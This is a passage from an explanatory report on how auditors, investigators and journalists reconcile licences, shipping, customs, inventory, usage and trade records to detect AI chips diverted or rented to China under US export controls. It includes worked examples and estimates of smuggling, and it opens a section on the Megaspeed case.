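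Avellar and Grunewald described this method before the November 2026 rule, and it needs adjusting because the rule's threshold depends on speed, not total work. For example, two customers might both run H100s at 40 per cent of their 16-bit speed, one using 700 chips for 30 days and the other using 2,000 for two days. The first does about five times as much total work, but the second computes nearly three times as fast.

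| | 700 chips for 30 days | 2,000 chips for two days |
|---|---|---|
| Total operations | about 7.2 × 10²³ | about 1.4 × 10²³ |
| Aggregate TPP | 11,060,000 | 31,600,000 |
| Above 12,000,000 TPP? | No | Yes |

The second customer does about a fifth of the work but is the only one to cross the threshold. An auditor therefore needs each customer's peak number of chips as well as the total, because a six-monthly total could hide a weekend of heavy use.

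Totals still help find customers the operator hasn't mentioned. In a 30-day month, 1,000 chips provide 720,000 chip-hours. If the operator billed its customers for 430,000 and used 50,000 itself, the other 240,000 were either idle or used by someone who isn't on the list, and the usage logs should show which.

The audit relies on logs that the operator keeps and could alter, and a front company can appear in them under a respectable name. A customer can also split its work among several operators. To detect this, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share information about customers, much as American banks share warnings about suspected money laundering. Competitors would be reluctant to exchange customer lists, so an independent body might have to match the names and tell the companies only about overlaps.

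The "relatively invasive" rating seems right, because an auditor can learn a good deal about a customer's business from bills and usage logs without ever seeing its data. Avellar and Grunewald would limit the audits to customers above a certain size in high-risk places. Under the present rule, a sensible threshold would be somewhat below 12,000,000 TPP, so that the audits also cover tenants that stay just under that figure.

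## The records that show where chips went

If an inspector in Johor finds 970 chips instead of 1,000, the next step is to find out how many arrived and who handled them on the way. That information is in ordinary commercial paperwork, which is split among several companies and governments.

### From the order to the loading bay

Suppose the Taiwanese server maker gets its licence and ships the 125 servers in February 2027. They fly to Singapore, and a lorry carries them across the causeway to Johor. The journey produces at least eight records.

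| Record | Contents | Who holds it | Who else may see it | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | Buyer, goods, price, delivery address | Buyer, seller | BIS, auditors | A reseller may stand in for the real buyer |
| Licence, or note of the exception claimed | Parties, site, quantity, conditions | Licence holder; BIS if it issued a licence | Reviewing departments, congressional committees | The application may have left something out, or the exception may not apply |
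| End-user statement | Signed promise about user and use | Seller | BIS, auditors | The signer may be lying, or may not know the tenants |
| Export declaration | Exporter, consignee, destination, value | Exporter, customs in the exporting country | Other agencies there | The exporter files it before departure, and plans can change |
| Commercial invoice | Seller, buyer, price, sometimes serial numbers | Buyer, seller | Customs, banks, auditors | The billing address may be in another country |
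| Air waybill or bill of lading | Shipper, consignee, route, weight | Carrier, freight forwarder | Customs, auditors | It may name only freight forwarders |
| Import declaration | Importer, tariff code, value, origin | Importer, Malaysian customs | Other Malaysian agencies | The description may be vague or false |
| Warehouse receipt | Boxes, date, signature | Warehouse, consignee | Auditors | Staff may count boxes without opening them |

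Before goods leave the United States, the exporter or its freight forwarder files an electronic export declaration in the Automated Export System, which issues an Internal Transaction Number as proof of filing. The number starts with an X and the date the system accepted the filing, so a date after the goods' flight needs explaining.

The Johor servers have no such number, because they never enter the United States. Taiwanese customs has a declaration for them, but BIS doesn't automatically get a copy. BIS knows what the server maker asked to ship, but unless the licence requires a report, it may not know what left Taipei or when.

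Invoices can be misleading about where chips went even when everyone is honest. In its annual report for fiscal 2025, Nvidia attributed 18 per cent of its revenue to customers billed in Singapore, but said that shipments there accounted for less than 2 per cent. Many customers run their invoicing from Singapore.

A single waybill can also omit the actual shipper or the final destination. When a freight forwarder combines several customers' goods, the airline issues it a master waybill, which may name only the forwarder and its agent. The forwarder then issues a house waybill naming the actual shipper and consignee. An auditor needs both waybills and the lorry's consignment note. The air waybill for the Johor servers ends in Singapore, so someone who saw only that record might conclude that the servers stayed there.

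The packing list may give serial numbers for the 125 servers but not for the 1,000 chips inside them. The server maker's build records show which chips went into which server, so an auditor should ask for those records early.

The paper trail is longer if the buyer uses a reseller. Avellar and Grunewald describe a market in which a few large distributors, such as TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, sell mainly to many small resellers around the world. Each sale has its own order and invoice, and a seller may know only its immediate customer.

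Avellar and Grunewald rate checks of export documents as having low effectiveness, partly because people can forge the documents. An auditor can reduce this risk by getting each record from whoever has the least reason to change it. For example, the airline's copy of a waybill is better evidence than the buyer's copy.

### After the servers arrive

Most of the trade paperwork stops once someone in Johor signs for the servers. After that, tracking them depends mostly on the operator's own records. The main one is the rack inventory, a database that lists each server's serial number, hall and rack. The operator and the manufacturer both keep warranty and repair records too. If a chip sold to Johor comes in for repair from an address in Hong Kong, the manufacturer may be the first to learn that it has moved. A smuggler can avoid this by using an independent repair shop.

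The EAR's ordinary record-keeping rules, in part 762, cover the documents of a transaction, such as contracts, invoices and letters about an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. They don't require the operator to keep an inventory, so a server that sits in its rack for three years needs no new record, because it isn't part of a new transaction. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extend the rules to inventory logs, which it already requires from data centres that are validated end users. BIS amended part 762 in its November 2026 rule, so an operator should check whether the current text requires an inventory.

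Without an inventory, an investigator knows only how many chips were delivered. Suppose nine of the Johor chips fail in the first two years, and the manufacturer takes them back and sends nine new ones. The shipping records now show 1,009 chips delivered, although the site has never had more than 1,000. If the operator then lawfully sells one eight-chip server, the site should have 992 chips.

Most operators keep an inventory of their servers anyway, because their engineers, insurers and lenders want one. But engineers often overwrite the old location when they move a server, so the inventory may show where the server is today but not where it was last March. An auditor should ask for the change history or old backups.

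### Reports that exist because of these controls

The licence exemption for American companies in the five added countries depends on a report sent directly to BIS. Morrison Foerster explains that the exporter, reexporter or transferor must file it. If an American cloud company's subsidiary in Johor passes its servers to another American company in Malaysia, the subsidiary is the transferor and would have to report the move. BIS should learn from these reports about shipments that never appear in the American export system, but it won't be able to identify the cloud company's tenants from a list of deliveries.

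According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026), the exception for recommender systems requires reporting and covers only computing used exclusively for that purpose. An auditor should ask any operator relying on the exception for its reports, because an operator without them may have needed a licence from the start.

The inventory logs and six-monthly reports of validated end users matter more than usual because deliveries to them have no individual licence files. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* covers nearly all the controlled items a data centre needs, but excludes one category of military goods.

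Foundries' quarterly reports on authorised designers can reach the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) four months after a sale. BIS's *Part 743*, in the version in force in March 2026, gives a foundry 30 days after each quarter ends to report. One quarter runs from 1 November to 31 January, so BIS might not hear about a sale on 1 November until 2 March, and the chips could have changed hands several times by then.

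The vetting form in each report has 21 yes-or-no questions. They include whether the designer's website is hosted in a different region from its office, whether the designer shares an address with a military facility, and whether company records contradict its stated size. The foundry doesn't have to give serial numbers or name the designer's customers, so the report doesn't show where the chips end up.

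BIS requires more detail about some other goods. An exporter that sends more than 100 of certain thermal cameras without an individual licence to any of a group of mostly allied countries must report each camera's serial number, if it has one. For some high-performance computers going to China and certain other countries, the exporter must report the serial numbers, the carrier and the waybill number by the end of the month after export. BIS could ask for the same information about AI servers going to Malaysia without creating a new kind of form.

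### Malaysian permits and notices

Host countries have their own records, such as permits. Malaysia has required them since July 2025 for the export, reexport, transshipment and transit of high-performance American AI chips, according to EconoTimes.

The permits apply to chips leaving Malaysia. The operator in Johor doesn't need one to import its 125 servers, or apparently to sell twenty of them to a company in Kuala Lumpur, although that sale may need a BIS licence. The trade ministry therefore can't use its permits to count the chips in Malaysia. The absence of a permit also doesn't prove that a chip stayed in the country, since a smuggler wouldn't apply for one.

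Malaysian customs holds import declarations, which help to fill the gap. *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the ministry was working with customs to find out whether chips imported by Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and its Malaysian affiliate had later left the country. Customs and enforcement agencies are also to help with a review of AI chip shipments, according to *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026).

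Malaysia plans to notify its 117 approved data centre projects of the American requirements once Washington officially communicates them, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Auditors should look for these notices in operators' files, because an operator that has a dated notice would struggle to claim later that it did not know the rules. That matters if prosecutors have to prove that it broke them wilfully.

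### How long the records last

Section 762.6 of the EAR sets the usual retention period at five years from the latest of the export, any reexport or diversion the company knows about, and any other end to the transaction. If the server maker ships in February 2027, it must keep the file until February 2032. If it learns that the operator sent some of the servers to Thailand in 2029, the five years for that transaction restart from the date of the move.

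Companies must keep export records for five years. The first chip controls date from October 2022, so companies can lawfully begin destroying records of the earliest controlled shipments in October 2027. Investigators who need those records should request them soon. Once BIS has requested a record, the company can't destroy it without written permission, even after the five years.

Other laws may require companies to keep documents for longer, so the accounts department may still have an invoice that is missing from the export department. Malaysian companies must keep accounting records for seven years, and since March 2025 the US Treasury has required companies to keep records of transactions covered by its sanctions for ten years.

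Usage logs are the records most likely to disappear. The EAR's ordinary rules were not written for them, and cloud companies often delete detailed logs after a few months to save on storage. A funding ministry that wants to check who used a data centre should set a retention period for logs in the grant agreement.

### Who can see what

BIS has the licence files and can review an exporter's shipping documents. It can also search American export filings, as can the Census Bureau and US Customs and Border Protection. Foreign companies that handle items subject to the EAR must keep records too, but BIS can't search their offices in places such as Johor. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that tracing chips through foreign companies is practical without formal cooperation between governments.

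US customs officers can open a shipment leaving California but not one leaving Taipei. Malaysian customs can inspect the shipment when it arrives, but may never see the BIS licence unless the importer or the US government supplies it.

Congress can see more licensing information than the public can. The Export Control Reform Act keeps this information confidential unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that releasing it is in the national interest. But the Act requires the government to give it to a congressional committee with jurisdiction if the committee's chair or most senior minority member asks. The committee can't publish confidential material unless its full membership decides that withholding it would be contrary to the national interest. So a committee may know the conditions on a Gulf data centre's licence but be unable to discuss them in public.

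An auditor has no special right to these records and sees only what the contract with the client allows. The client can help by downloading its own filings from the American customs system, which is safer than relying on copies from the sales department. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that, if BIS ever accredits auditors, they should get secure access to the relevant export filings.

Journalists usually have to rely on public or commercially sold records. US customs releases information from the cargo lists of ships using American ports, and commercial firms sell it in searchable databases. Those lists leave out air freight, which is how many AI servers travel, and companies can ask customs to withhold their names. The firms also sell records from some other countries, including India and Vietnam. These can include the importer's name and a description of the goods, but they sometimes contain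 misspelt names, duplicate entries or descriptions as vague as "computer parts".

National trade statistics are free and cover air freight, but they don't name companies. Servers come under tariff heading 8471, which also includes laptops. A sudden rise in Malaysian imports from Taiwan under that heading is worth investigating, but a journalist can't tell from it how many H100s arrived. Company accounts, court filings and people willing to share documents may be more useful.

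### Who used the chips

Even perfect shipping records don't show who uses the chips once they are installed. When a tenant in Beijing logs in to a server in Johor, no goods move, so nobody issues a waybill or files a customs declaration.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not treat renting out computers as an export in 2024, so its licence files probably don't show who used a Malaysian data centre that year. Some newer licences are an exception. For H200s going to China, for example, BIS requires applicants to list certain remote users.

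Otherwise, the evidence is with the operator and its business partners.

| Record | What it can show | Its main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant contract | Customer's name, chips promised, right to sublet | The customer may be a reseller or a front company |
| Identity and ownership file | Headquarters, parent company, directors | It goes out of date when the owner changes |
| Invoices and bank payments | Who paid, how much and from where | Another company may pay on the user's behalf |
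| Account and login records | Named administrators, times, network addresses | Users can share accounts or connect through another country |
| Allocation and usage logs | Which chips each customer had, and when | The operator can alter or delete them |

The first four help identify the customer, while the allocation and usage logs show how much computing it had. An auditor needs both kinds to apply the 12,000,000 TPP threshold. A tenant list without chip counts can't show that a Chinese company exceeded the threshold, and a log showing 900 chips under "Customer 14" doesn't show whether that customer is Chinese.

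The detail in the logs depends on what the operator sells. An operator that runs the software that assigns jobs may know which chips worked on each job and for how long. If the operator rents out whole servers and leaves the customer to install its own software, it may know only that the customer had those servers from, say, March to June. That is enough to calculate the TPP available to the customer, but it won't show what the customer did with the chips, so any evidence for the recommender exception would have to come from the customer.

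When companies rent chips through a reseller, the data centre operator's logs may show one account using 900 chips, while the companies' names are in the reseller's files.

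## Comparing the records to find a bypass

Anyone arranging a bypass will try to make each document look right by itself, but will find it much harder to make the records of the seller, carrier, customs service and operator all agree. Investigators therefore compare these records and look for chips or customers that appear in one but not in another.

Suppose a Thai company builds a data centre, larger than the one in Johor, in Rayong, south-east of Bangkok, and the Thai government pays a third of the cost. BIS licenses 10,000 H100s for the site, and the server maker ships them from Taiwan during 2027 in 1,250 eight-chip servers. In March 2028 the government sends an auditor, who collects these figures.

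| Stage | Source | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed | BIS licence | 10,000 |
| Exported | Taiwanese export declarations, packing lists | 10,000 |
| Imported | Thai import declarations | 10,000 |
| Received | The site's intake log | 9,200 |
| Installed | The auditor's count of the racks | 8,400 |
| Rented to companies with Chinese parents | Contracts, usage logs, ownership checks | 900 |

The 900 rented chips are among the 8,400 in the racks.

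### Fixing the starting point

The auditor begins by recording the authorised quantity, the parties and the site address from the licence and any amendments. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that auditors compare these details with the invoice, purchase order and end-user statement before tracing the goods. If an invoice names a consignee that is not on the licence, the auditor can record a finding without counting the chips.

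The figures also need a common unit and date. Licences may list quantities in chips, invoices in servers and waybills in boxes, so the auditor converts everything to chips. The auditor then chooses a cut-off date, such as 1 March 2028, so that a server arriving during the audit doesn't look like a discrepancy.

An operator may import fewer chips than the licence allows, since the licence sets a maximum. In Rayong the licensed, exported and imported totals are all 10,000, so any problem arose after the chips entered Thailand.

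### Matching serial numbers

Next, the auditor makes a table with a row for each chip and a column for each stage of its journey. Using the server maker's build records, the auditor can fill in eight rows from one server's serial number.

Avellar and Grunewald propose tracing a random sample of chips through the whole chain of documents, a method they compare with certification schemes for sustainable commodities. Sampling is sensible for a manufacturer with customers in fifty countries. A sample may show that chips are missing, but the auditor in Rayong also needs to know how many and which ones. If the lists are electronic, comparing all 10,000 serial numbers takes little longer than comparing 100. Paper waybills take longer to check, though Avellar and Grunewald expect language models to do much of the reading.

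Serial numbers can reveal problems that totals hide. If 200 of the 8,400 chips in the racks were not on the export list, the site would hold only 8,200 of the licensed chips. The auditor would have to ask where the 200 unlisted chips came from, and look for 200 more missing chips than the totals suggested.

In this case every chip in the racks is on the export list. The comparison shows that 800 chips cleared Thai customs but were never entered in the intake log, and another 800 were logged but are not in the racks.

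### Explaining each gap

The operator's manager may offer one explanation for all 1,600 missing chips, such as a delay in finishing the second hall. The auditor should not accept it for both lists, because the first 800 went missing while an importer, a haulier and a warehouse were handling them. The operator signed for the other 800, so it has to show what happened to them afterwards.

There are several innocent explanations, and each should have left a record.

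| Explanation | Gap it could explain | Record that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Phased delivery | Customs to intake log | Warehouse receipt with serial numbers, storage invoices |
| The same servers shipped twice | Customs to intake log | Papers for the return journey, the same serial numbers in two shipments |
| Spares | Intake log to racks | Storeroom inventory |
| Repairs | Intake log to racks | The manufacturer's return and replacement records |
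| Servers logged twice | Intake log to racks | Duplicate serial numbers in the log |

The operator says that delivery is phased and that 100 servers are in a warehouse near Bangkok's airport until the second hall is ready. The auditor visits the warehouse, finds all 100 and matches their serial numbers to the first list. That accounts for all 800 chips in the first gap, although the auditor still has to check that the licence allows the operator to store them away from the site. A warehouse receipt alone would have been weaker evidence, because someone could have moved the servers the next day.

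The shipping records can also include the same server twice. If 100 faulty servers had gone back to Taiwan and then returned to Thailand, customs in both countries would have counted 1,250 deliveries of only 1,150 different servers. In the site's own log, a clerk might record a server once at the loading bay and again when it leaves the storeroom.

Correcting the site's log can change the size of each gap but not their total. If the clerk had logged 12 servers twice, only 9,104 chips would have arrived. The second gap would shrink to 704 and the first would grow to 896, so the total would still be 1,600.

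Repairs are very unlikely to explain 800 missing chips, even if chips at a new site fail more often than the replacement rate of 0.45 per cent a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite. At that rate, about 41 of the 9,200 chips would fail in a year. If each repair takes a month, three or four would be away at any time. Even if the operator sent away a whole eight-chip server for every failure, only about 28 chips would be missing at once.

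In Rayong, the auditor finds 30 servers in the storeroom. The manufacturer, whose records the operator cannot alter, confirms that it has three more for repair. That leaves 67 servers:

800 − (30 × 8) − (3 × 8) = 536 chips

These 536 chips are unaccounted for, but that alone doesn't show that anyone diverted them. The operator may have sold them lawfully or lent them to another of its sites without asking BIS, or they may have been stolen.

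Data centre software usually records when it last received a signal from each machine, and these dates may help explain the missing servers. If all 67 stopped sending signals on the same weekend, the auditor should ask for that weekend's gate records and camera footage. If they stopped one at a time over a year, breakdowns and careless paperwork become more likely.

### From the racks to the tenants

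The auditor now has to account for the use of the 8,400 chips in the racks. The contracts and allocation logs show 7,300 assigned to tenants and 400 to the operator's own engineers on the cut-off date. The other 700 are idle, which brings the total to 8,400. If the operator had contracted to provide tenants with 9,000 chips at the same time, it would have been either overselling its capacity or running chips in a building the auditor had not seen.

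Three of the tenants are a Singaporean games studio with 400 chips, a Thai advertising firm with 300 and a Dutch translation company with 200. None looks especially important. But when the auditor traces their shareholders, all three belong to the same group in Hangzhou:

900 × 15,800 = 14,220,000 TPP

This is above the 12,000,000 threshold for significant compute, so the operator needed a licence under section 744.24 to provide the service. The games studio's contract began in June 2027, the advertising firm's in September and the translation company's in January 2028. Before the third contract, the group had 700 chips, or 11,060,000 TPP, which is below the threshold, so the auditor should look for a licence that was in force when that contract began.

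If the three tenants had unrelated Chinese parents, the auditor should report the separate figures as well as the total, because BIS might not add them together.

All 900 chips are still in their racks with the right serial numbers. The operator would have needed the same licence if all 10,000 chips had been present.

### Electricity as evidence

A data centre's electricity use is harder to fake than a spreadsheet, especially if the power company supplies the readings, but it is poor evidence of how many chips are on the site.

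An eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts. Assume that cooling and other equipment add 30 per cent:

1,250 servers × 10.2 kW × 1.3 ≈ 16.6 MW

1,050 servers × 10.2 kW × 1.3 ≈ 13.9 MW

At full load, the site would therefore draw roughly 17 megawatts with 10,000 chips and 14 with 8,400. But chips are rarely all at full load, because tenants finish jobs, leave machines idle overnight or run software that uses only part of each chip. If demand averaged 84 per cent of the maximum, 10,000 chips would draw about as much power as 8,400 at full load. The weather also affects how much power the cooling needs.

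A reading of 14 megawatts therefore fits either number. A reading of 17 would be more useful, because the 8,400 chips the auditor found could not draw that much. Something else on the site would be using about three megawatts, possibly undeclared servers.

Meters on individual racks are better evidence than the site's main meter. A server that is switched on draws power even when idle, so a rack whose reading falls to zero and stays there is either switched off or empty. The auditor can compare the date the reading fell to zero with the date the servers stopped communicating.

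Electricity readings will not show who is using the chips, and they may not show what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart think that if an operator wanted to hide a chip's work, it would be difficult to classify that work from measures such as power consumption.

Analysts do use electricity to estimate computing power when a large error is acceptable. Epoch AI, a research organisation, converted OpenAI's disclosed total power capacity into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. That estimate is useful for comparing companies, but an error of a few per cent would exceed the computing power of the entire Rayong site.

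### The same comparison at a foundry

At a foundry, an investigator can compare the number of wafers started with the number of working dies, packaged chips and finished products.

Say a Japanese-owned designer orders an inspection chip with a single 250-square-millimetre die, made at 7 nanometres. The foundry starts 1,000 wafers. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 240 of these dies, and in this example 80 per cent of them work:

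1,000 × 240 × 80% = 192,000 good dies

The packager should therefore produce somewhat fewer than 192,000 chips. If it reports only 96,000, it has scrapped half the dies, kept them in stock, sent them elsewhere or put two in each package. Two dies would bring each package to 45.5 billion transistors, well above the 30 billion limit that the designer relied on to avoid a licence. The packager's assembly drawings should show how many dies each package holds, or the investigator can have a laboratory open one of the chips and count them.

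Low yield, meaning that a small share of dies work, is the main innocent explanation for a gap at a foundry. Yield can be low for a new design, so the investigator should use the foundry's test results for each wafer instead of an industry average. Timing can also produce a false gap, because wafers can take months to become finished chips. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* therefore counts components in the quarter when manufacturers used them, even if the finished chips sold later. An investigator should likewise follow each batch through the factories, since the chips packaged in one quarter may come mostly from wafers made in earlier quarters.

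The numbers can all match even when the declared customer is false, so the investigator should look for the product the declared designer said it was making. If the designer ordered 190,000 inspection chips, factories somewhere should be buying inspection machines that contain them. Finding no such machines would suggest that the customer is false, but finding the same die inside another company's AI processor would be much stronger evidence, as it was in the Sophgo case.

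### National trade statistics

National trade records can be compared in the same way. When Malaysia exports a server to China, both customs services should record it, so China's imports from Malaysia should roughly equal Malaysia's exports to China. Statisticians call this comparing mirror data.

Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Import values usually include freight and insurance, and goods that leave in December may arrive in January, but neither could explain a gap this large.

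Smuggling would explain the pattern well. Selling export-controlled chips within China is not illegal, so an importer there has little reason to hide them from Chinese customs, but an exporter in Malaysia has good reason to declare them as something else.

Malaysian customs officers have caught people declaring servers as other goods. In June 2026, they seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport that had been declared as "computer components" (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). In another case, servers declared as electric components were travelling from one Asian country to another (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). If shipments like these get through, Malaysia's figures for server exports will not include them.

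#### Why the figures can mislead

A mismatch can also have lawful causes. China generally attributes imports to the country where the goods were made, while an exporting country records where it believes they are going. If a factory in Penang sells ordinary servers to a distributor in Hong Kong that resells them in Shenzhen, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. An analyst can test for this by counting Malaysia's server exports to Hong Kong and Singapore as exports to China and seeing how much of the gap remains.

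The same practice can hide smuggling. A server made in Taiwan and smuggled through Malaysia should appear in China's figures as Taiwanese if the importer declares its origin correctly, so the Malaysian gap would not include it.

Transit trade also makes the records harder to compare. Countries usually exclude goods that only pass through from their trade figures, but they count goods that a local company imports and then sells abroad. Hong Kong is a particular problem because it has its own customs statistics. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) notes that United Nations data count a chip shipped from Hong Kong to mainland China as an export, which somewhat inflates the world total of about $800 billion for 2023.

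Customs codes describe the product that crosses the border, not the parts inside it. AEI calculates that the United States must import about 15 per cent of the world's chips on balance, yet its official chip imports are only $40 billion, or 3 per cent of the world total. Much of the difference presumably arrives inside phones, computers and servers. An analyst who searches only for chips will therefore miss most AI processors, but widening the search to computers will also bring in laptops.

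Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023, according to Tom's Hardware. An increase that large almost certainly includes many AI servers. But Malaysia was building data centres quickly, and companies were hurrying to buy before the AI Diffusion Rule took effect, so the surge does not show that the chips went on to China.

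Value per kilogram can help distinguish servers from laptops. A 130-kilogram, eight-chip server worth $250,000 works out at about $1,900 a kilogram, while an $800 laptop that weighs two kilograms with its packaging works out at $400 a kilogram. If the average value per kilogram rises sharply, the shipments probably include more AI servers. This method works only where the statistics include weight, and false declarations can still hide the servers.

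Records of individual shipments are useful for identifying routes and companies. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, less than 0.5 per cent of the gap that Juniewicz found. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned and warns that its figures almost certainly understate the total, so Juniewicz's evidence is better for judging whether the problem is large.

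### Estimates of smuggling

The latest detailed estimate is in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), also by Juniewicz. It estimates that about 660,000 H100-equivalents of computing power had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the peak 8-bit speed of one H100, so a newer chip such as the B200 counts as more than two. The middle estimate is about a third of China's total computing power.

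Juniewicz combined two separate calculations. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors or journalists say smugglers diverted. It then allows for false or exaggerated allegations, for chips that may never have reached China, and for smuggling that nobody detected. The middle result is 530,000.

Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how much smuggling goes undetected. If investigators have found 100,000 smuggled chips, the true total could be a million, at a detection rate of 10 per cent, or 125,000, at a rate of 80 per cent. Epoch AI considers rates across roughly that range, with 25 per cent in the middle. It bases this choice partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, but nobody knows whether chip smugglers are caught as often as tax cheats.

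The calculation also depends heavily on two uncertain cases. The allegations about Super Micro's servers and about Megaspeed, which the next section covers, account for almost nine-tenths of the listed total. The indictment in the Super Micro case explicitly places only $510 million of the $2.5 billion worth of servers in China.

The second calculation starts with the Chinese resale market. Epoch AI multiplies the probable number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers that arrange their own smuggling. Journalists had found roughly 70 to 100 sellers, whose sales ranged from a few hundred chips a year to many thousands. This method gives a middle estimate of 700,000.

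It borrows heavily from an earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers who gave their stock listed an average of about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for separate cards. CNAS calculated that the listings implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s but called the data "patchy and likely unreliable", since sellers can exaggerate or advertise the same chips twice. Its estimate for 2024 also used other evidence.

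Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, later extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. Epoch AI compares the results with its own.

| Estimate | Period | Middle figure | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| Zakaria | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

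The three estimates are broadly similar, but they aren't independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI adopted much of the CNAS method, so an error in the CNAS estimate could affect all three. They differ most on which types of chip were smuggled. Epoch AI's chip count for the two years is about 25% higher than Zakaria's, but its estimate of total computing power is almost 50% higher because it assumes that newer chips made up a larger share.

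The trade figures are a more independent check. Epoch AI equates the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case with about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At the same price, the $3.2 billion gap in the Malaysian data would buy about 180,000, a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's middle estimate, which is plausible for one route among several. SemiAnalysis's figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts could power about 900,000 H100s at the rate used for Rayong. That is also within Epoch AI's range, although SemiAnalysis published its figure almost seven months later.

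Nvidia said in 2025 that "there is no evidence of chip diversion", according to Tom's Hardware. This was before prosecutors charged the men linked to Super Micro and before Malaysian officers made the seizures described above. If Nvidia meant that no diversion takes place, the statement is now very hard to defend. Nvidia could still reasonably argue that the total is uncertain, since the highest figure in Epoch AI's range is more than five times the lowest.

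### Estimates of remote use

None of these smuggling estimates includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and estimates of where chips are located don't count them as Chinese either. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, but a Chinese company may be using a server that these figures count as Malaysian or Japanese.

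In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud provider, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). At 36,000 TPP each, the chips total 540 million TPP, 45 times the threshold BIS later set. Carnegie wrote in May 2026 that such arrangements were neither secret nor illegal under US law at the time. It also expected Chinese customers to use much of the new capacity in South-East Asia, under contracts lasting five to seven years.

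The total for rented compute is much less certain than the total for smuggling. A May 2026 post, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts it between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The calculation starts with the roughly 16 million that the main American cloud providers hold, out of 20 million sold worldwide since 2022, and allows for what American AI companies rent. The upper figure is a limit on what could be available, not a forecast, because banks, universities and thousands of other customers also rent chips. Reaching even the lower figure would take about 20 deals the size of Tencent's.

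Another approach is to estimate how much computing power Chinese companies need and subtract what they have at home. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the demand at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, almost the same as a colleague's separate count of the supply. According to the article, both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. Subtraction also magnifies errors. If each total were wrong by 10 per cent in opposite directions, the difference would be wrong by about 560,000 H100-equivalents, more than 16 times the size of the Tencent deal.

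Nvidia has argued publicly that cloud services benefit the United States. In 2025 a spokesperson said that having the world's cloud services run on American infrastructure "promotes national and economic security" (Fudzilla, 2025). This argument concerns whether to allow rentals and does not help estimate how much Chinese companies use them.

Cloud providers hold much of this information but do not publish it. BIS should soon have better figures from operators seeking licences before the grace period ends in February 2027. It will still lack figures on rentals below the threshold and on those of operators that fail to apply.

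## The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed International is a Singapore company that rents out AI chips, most of them in Malaysian data centres. By 2025 it was a major Nvidia customer, and US investigators have suspected since 2024 that it broke export controls. The company denies wrongdoing, and as of late November 2026 no prosecutor appears to have charged it.

Megaspeed has been accused of moving chips to China, renting them unlawfully to Chinese companies, and hiding who owned it. People often conflate these accusations, but any one could be true without the others, and checking each one requires different records.

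### A new company with very large orders

Megaspeed split from a Chinese gaming company in 2023, according to TBPN Digest's *Singaporean firm Mega Speed scrutinized by US officials* (2025). In a letter to the Commerce Department, Republican senator Cotton (2025) identified the parent as 7Road, which he described as owned by the Chinese government.

In June 2024 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, entertained several large Asian customers at a bar in Taipei. One was Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive who is not related to him. Her company went on to buy $2 billion of Nvidia technology over the following year, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*.

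Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported Nvidia equipment worth thousands of times its own cash, according to Thairath Online. At least some of the funding seems to have come from a customer. Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026) describes a services agreement that Megaspeed signed in January 2024 with Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. A prepayment of up to $474 million followed five months later.

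Cloud companies often buy servers with their customers' advance payments, so a shortage of cash does not prove that Megaspeed was a front. But a seller that noticed the shortage in 2024 should have asked where the money came from, and an honest answer would probably have led to Alibaba.

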